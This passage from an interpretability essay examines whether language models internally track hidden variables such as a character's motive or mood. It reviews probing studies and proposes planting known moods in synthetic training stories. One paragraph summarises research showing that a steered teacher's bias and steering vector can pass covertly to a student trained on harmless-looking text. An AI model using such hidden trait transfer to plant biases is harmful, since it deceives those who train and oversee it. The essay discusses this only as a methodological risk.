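The last result would be evidence against the model computing the motive once and reusing it, but not conclusive evidence, because the model might represent the motive nonlinearly or in several places. Researchers would also learn little from the swaps if the model can't answer the three questions reliably. They could limit the swaps to stories where the model answers the questions correctly, but the results would then apply only to those stories.

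### Mixed motives and other limits

Real donors often have more than one motive, and the table doesn't determine what they would do, because that depends on how their motives combine. Suppose Nadia is concerned about Ben and also wants to impress the manager. If either motive is enough on its own, she gives when the gift is anonymous, because she is concerned, and when the bills are paid, because the manager is watching. If she needs both motives, she gives in neither case.

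Researchers could give each motive its own strength and train a separate probe for each motive. They would need labels for the strengths and a rule for combining them, and a story's events don't determine either. They could state both in the story, but then they would be testing whether the model follows a stated rule.

The design also can't test for motives that people hide from themselves. If Nadia sincerely believes that she gives out of concern but would never give anonymously, the table classifies her motive as reputation, and Nadia would probably object. A positive result would cover only three motives for one kind of act. To find out whether the model represents guilt more generally, researchers would have to test the same direction, without retraining it, on cases in which someone apologizes or works an extra shift.

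## Planting a known hidden variable in the training text

Othello made a good test because a program could compute the true board after every move. Researchers can get much of the same advantage with text by choosing a hidden variable themselves, letting it influence the writing, and then training a new network on the text alone. They then know the variable's true value at every token. If they also know exactly how it affects the words, they can calculate the ceiling instead of estimating it.

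Some existing data comes close to this. Chess records include the players' ratings, and Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used them as labels to train a probe on a network that had learned to predict moves. The probe separated players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 much better than a probe on an untrained network did. This is encouraging because skill is a property of a person. But nobody knows how well a perfect reader could judge a player's rating from the moves.

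### A running estimate of a hidden state

Suppose a diary records each night with one word, "slept" or "awake". The writer is either calm or anxious, with a 90% chance of staying in the same mood from one night to the next. An anxious writer lies awake on 30% of nights and a calm one on 10%. A reader who knows all this, but never learns the mood, can update an estimate of it after every word with Bayes's rule:

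P(anxious | word) = P(word | anxious) × P(anxious) / P(word)

If the reader starts at 50% and the first word is "awake", the estimate rises to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.75

The mood may change before the next night, so the estimate first falls to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A second "awake" would then raise it to 0.875, while "slept" would lower it to about 0.64.

Researchers call this running probability distribution a belief state. This belief is the reader's estimate of the hidden variable, unlike Lena's belief about her keys, which was itself the hidden variable.

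Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences of this kind, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They looked for a linear map from the activations to the belief state of an ideal reader. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal reader's belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the map recovered the same fractal from the network's activations. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the map wasn't flexible enough to produce the fractal on its own.

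In the diary, each estimate of the mood implies a different chance that the next word is "awake". An estimate of 75% anxious, for example, implies a 24% chance. A probe that seems to find the estimate of the mood might therefore still be finding only the network's prediction of the next word.

To separate belief states from next-bit predictions, Shai and colleagues used a process that produces two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. In this process, several belief states lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between belief states in the activations closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that was useful only for predicting later bits. The researchers could recover the full belief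 state only by combining all the layers, so a probe on one layer would have missed much of it.

A board position is a special case of a belief state, with no uncertainty because the moves fully determine the position. Shai and colleagues also suggest that a language model has to infer which user it is dealing with, and then that user's current state. They didn't test this suggestion, and they didn't intervene on the activations.

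Real text depends on many hidden variables at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into 432 symbols. Tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The trained network used about 10, with a separate set of perpendicular directions for each process. This should help probes that look for one variable at a time. However, even when the processes depended on each other, networks tended to separate them early in training, which made their predictions worse. A person's guilt and anxiety surely depend on each other, so a network might at first represent them as more independent than they are.

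### Eight states on a ring

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) moved the experiment from artificial symbols to something like English. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, was the teacher that wrote the text. Jerpelea chose eight directions from a sparse autoencoder for the teacher and steered it along one of them at every token. The directions were nearly perpendicular, rarely occurred together in natural text, and changed which words the teacher chose. Jerpelea selected them without regard to their meaning and preferred ones whose effect was hard to spot.

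The hidden variable is which of the eight directions is active. It follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The eight states form a ring, and at each token the variable has a 95% chance of staying where it is and a 2.5% chance of moving to each neighbor. It therefore stays in a state for 20 tokens on average.

The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, about 102 million tokens in total. The text looks ordinary at a glance but has flaws. For example, one sample about a video game includes a quote from somebody called "L3 urea".

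Jerpelea applied the steering only to the token being written, not to the stored activations for earlier text, so each new token depended only on the visible text and the current state. This makes it possible to calculate how well an ideal observer could do. The observer runs the teacher on the same text in all eight states, compares the probability each state gives to the token that came next, and updates its estimate as the diary's reader does. It identified the correct state 76.2% of the time. Its errors are unavoidable because the first few words after a switch often fit the old state as well as the new one.

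Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter student network from scratch on the documents, without giving it access to the teacher or the states. Jerpelea also trained two control students, one on unsteered text by the same teacher and the other on text steered along the same eight directions. The steered control text had the same 95% chance of staying in the current state, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven. Jerpelea fitted linear probes on 4,000 new documents from the ring and tested them on 1,000 more.

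| Reader | Names the correct state | Match with the ideal observer's probabilities (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.5% | |
| Control student, same states without the ring | 52% | 0.41 |
| Ring student | 57.7% | 0.49 |
| Ideal observer | 76.2% | |

The student trained on unsteered text named the state more accurately than chance but matched the ideal observer's probabilities poorly. Its better-than-chance accuracy is not surprising, since the eight directions correspond to features that also occur in natural text.

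### Two questions about the same score

Jerpelea describes the student's accuracy as about three quarters of the ceiling, which is 57.7 / 76.2. But that ratio gives the student credit for what anyone could get by guessing. Measured from chance, the student recovers this share of the headroom, the gap between floor and ceiling:

(57.7 − 12.5) / (76.2 − 12.5) = 45.2 / 63.7 ≈ 71%

Measured from the control student that saw the same states, it recovers

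(57.7 − 52) / (76.2 − 52) = 5.7 / 24.2 ≈ 24%

The 71% is the share of the available information about the current state that a linear probe can find in the student. It is the relevant measure of whether the network tracks the variable, and it is high for a student that never had access to the teacher. The 24% measures how far the student improves on a network that represents the eight states but not the order in which they follow each other. It is a better measure of whether the network has learned how the variable changes, and it is much less impressive.

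Even so, 24% isn't the share of the ring that the student learned, because part of the 24.2-point gap comes from the ideal observer also knowing the teacher's exact word probabilities. To measure the value of knowing the ring alone, one could compare this observer with a second one that has the same word probabilities but assumes a switch can lead anywhere.

Jerpelea doesn't report a text-only baseline, such as a classifier trained on counts of roughly the last 20 words, so we can't tell how close word counts alone would come to the student's 57.7%.

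### Why the text before the first switch matters

If the ring student's lead over the control comes from knowing which states are neighbors, the lead should disappear when that knowledge can't help. Jerpelea repeated the probing test using only the start of each document, before the variable first switched. At that point the variable has no earlier state, so knowing the ring barely helps even the ideal observer. The two students' scores became indistinguishable, as this explanation predicts.

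The same restriction mattered even more for testing whether the student represents the eight states themselves in a ring. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages in two dimensions. They formed a circle in the right order. But just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. Such traces pull each state's average towards those of its neighbors, which can produce a circle even if the student has learned nothing about the ring.

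Text before the first switch contains no traces of an earlier state. When Jerpelea used only that text, the circle disappeared from the two main dimensions. Jerpelea then searched all the dimensions for a plane in which the averages formed a ring, and found one that explained 38% of the variance between them. Eight states can form a ring in 2,520 different orders, and the true order fitted best. Even if this layer was chosen as the best of the student's 12, the true order would rank first by chance at most about 0.5% of the time. In both control students, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle.

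I find this the most interesting result in the experiment, because the eight directions had no similarity in meaning that could explain the order. Networks may represent two states as similar just because one often follows the other. If so, part of the orderly arrangement of emotion vectors could come from which emotions often follow each other in stories. Jerpelea calls the evidence correlational because there were no interventions on the student. The experiment also tested only one kind of ring, one teacher and one set of directions.

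### Inferring a common cause

A bad mood might make someone skip breakfast and snap at a colleague. Neither event causes the other, but a reader who learns of one should expect the other, because both can come from the mood. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used meaningless symbols to test whether networks can make this kind of inference.

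They trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. One symbol stood for a cause and the other two for its effects, and each could be positive or negative. The order was random, so the cause sometimes came last and the transformer had to infer it. Three contexts used different symbols, and an effect matched its cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the context.

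At 80%, one positive effect makes a positive cause four times as likely as a negative one. Two positive effects raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If one effect is positive and the other negative, they cancel out and the probability is 50%.

For each network, the researchers chose one context in which they never trained it to predict the cause after both effects. It could get these cases right only by applying what it had learned in the other contexts. The networks mostly did so, but their predictions were underconfident when the two effects agreed. Inside the networks, one direction encoded whether the evidence was positive, negative or balanced, and the last normalization step strengthened the prediction when there were two effects instead of one.

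Mohammadpour and Franke also intervened. After the network had read one effect, they changed its activations along this direction and checked its predictions for both the cause and the other effect. In the 80% context, a network that gives the cause an 80% chance of being positive should give the unseen effect a chance of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The two predictions changed together roughly as Bayes's rule requires, and did so most accurately in the 90% context. This goes beyond Jerpelea's evidence because it shows the network uses one estimate for two different predictions. The donor experiment looks for the same kind of pattern with a motive. But in these sequences every group includes the cause, so the text constantly provides a check on the network's guesses. Stories seldom state a character's motive so reliably, and the researchers say their results don't transfer directly to large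 models.

### Following a story sentence by sentence

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave short stories to an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked it after every sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The ratings changed sensibly with the plot. In one story, happiness fell when the hero tumbled into a hole, sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped below, and both reversed when he rescued them.

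The researchers then gave the model the stories without any questions and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations. On new stories, the probes had a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering also changed the ratings, often including those for related emotions. For example, steering towards sadness raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings.

This is evidence that the activations contain a changing estimate of a story's mood even when nobody asks for one. It is weaker evidence that the model represents emotion in a special way, because the probes did almost as well on a deliberately arbitrary set of concepts (error 0.11). The arrangement of the six emotions closely matched human ratings of valence and arousal (r = 0.93), but this comparison uses only 15 distances, one for each pair of emotions.

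The labels are also the model's own ratings, so a probe can predict a rating correctly even if the model has misread the story. The ratings describe a whole story instead of a particular character, which Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. *Stories in Space* lacks a known true value for its psychological variable. Jerpelea's experiment has a known true state, but that state has no psychological meaning. Planting a mood or a motive could provide a variable with both psychological meaning and a known true value.

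### Planting a goal

Researchers have already planted something like a motive in training data other than text. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the moves of simulated agents on a 7×7 grid. Each agent had to visit colored squares in a certain order, but the training data included only what the agents observed and did, not their goals.

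Linear probes could nevertheless identify an agent's current goal more often than chance. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% near the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible goals. The probes' confidence also increased as the agent moved and its goal became clearer. An agent's first steps often fit several goals, so the highest achievable accuracy is probably well below 100%.

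For each goal, Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a small linear edit to the network's activations. By applying these edits in a new order, they could make the network complete longer tasks than any in its training data. The edits worked best in the middle layers, although probes could read the goal from the middle layers through the last layer. But the researchers trained the edits to produce the right behavior, so the edits may not work through the representation that the probes found.

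Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated something closer to the café example. Their pedestrians prefer some kinds of place to others and may wrongly believe that a place is closed. The simulation provided true labels for beliefs and desires, which real movement data lacks. But the researchers trained their network on those labels, so its estimates didn't arise from prediction alone. Even so, its F1 score was only 33% for identifying which places a pedestrian believed were closed.

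Their study also shows that an approximate upper limit on accuracy can mislead. They compared the network with a Bayesian predictor meant to be close to the best possible, but halfway along a route, the network predicted the destination correctly 36.3% of the time and the Bayesian predictor 34.8%. The Bayesian predictor had to estimate each pedestrian's preferences from past visits, so unlike Jerpelea's ideal observer, it was not a true upper limit.

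### Planting a mood or a motive

To plant a mood, researchers could replace the eight meaningless directions with private instructions to a writing model:

1. Give each character a mood, such as calm or anxious, and a rule for how it changes. A letter from the bank might make anxiety more likely, and the mood would usually last through a conversation about something else.
2. Have the model write one sentence at a time. Its prompt contains the visible story and the character's current mood, with an instruction not to name the mood.
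3. Remove the instructions and train a new network on the stories alone.
4. Calculate the ceiling by comparing how probable the writing model finds each sentence under each mood.
5. Train a control network on stories with the same moods but random changes that don't depend on events.

Parts of this method already exist. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes a simulated user with an explicit mental state that changes during a conversation and guides what the user does next. *MemAudit* (2026) fixes each simulated user's hidden state in advance, then has the user ask for help with a related topic without stating that hidden state.

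The fourth step needs care. If researchers discard sentences that still mention the mood, the remaining sentences no longer have the probabilities the writing model gave them, so the calculated ceiling will be slightly wrong.

Steering the writing model with an emotion vector would be closer to Jerpelea's method, but it also risks teaching the student to detect odd word choices left by a fear vector without teaching it anything about fear. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that training a student on harmless-looking text from a steered teacher can transfer both the teacher's bias and the steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students learned the vector whether or not they picked up the trait it was supposed to produce. To check for this problem, researchers could test the student's probe on stories by human writers,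 and ask readers whether they can tell which characters are afraid.

A motive would stay the same for longer than a mood, so the evidence for it should build up over a story. Suppose Nadia is equally likely to be motivated by concern or by reputation. When others are watching, she gives 90% of the time with either motive. When nobody can know, she still gives 90% of the time if she is motivated by concern, but only 10% if she is motivated by reputation. After a public gift, an ideal reader should still put the probability of concern at 50%, but after an anonymous one they should raise it to 90%. A probe that reacts to generous behavior in general would respond to both gifts, so this test can distinguish it from a probe that tracks motive. As in the café example, the training text would need enough anonymous gifts, because those are the cases that separate the two explanations.

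Even then, the labels would show only what the writing model was told to portray. Told to make a character "anxious", it may produce a stereotype, and the student model would learn that stereotype instead of how anxious people write.

### Why learnable doesn't mean learned

Success in such an experiment would show that a network can learn to estimate a mood or motive just by predicting text. It wouldn't show that Claude or Llama has learned to do this, because researchers would have built the stories so that the variable appeared often, stayed consistent and helped predict the text. In ordinary text, motives are mixed and often don't affect the next few words, so a model might predict nearly as well by relying on topic and style. A failure would also be inconclusive, because a model with 110 million parameters may be too small to learn what a much larger one can.

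Looking for belief states in an existing model is much harder. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features that might together encode probabilities over several hidden states. In the main test, a group's combined features had to predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of 13 candidate groups passed, and none of three random groups did. The candidate with the best steering result seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, which is a grammatical property rather than a psychological one such as a motive. Most other candidates had steering scores that overlapped with those of the random groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and notes that there are no true labels to check it against.

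Stories with planted moods could supply those labels. Researchers could run the stories through an existing model without training it on them, and probe its activations for each character's mood. The ceiling on accuracy would still be known, and a successful probe would be evidence about that model, at least for this kind of story.
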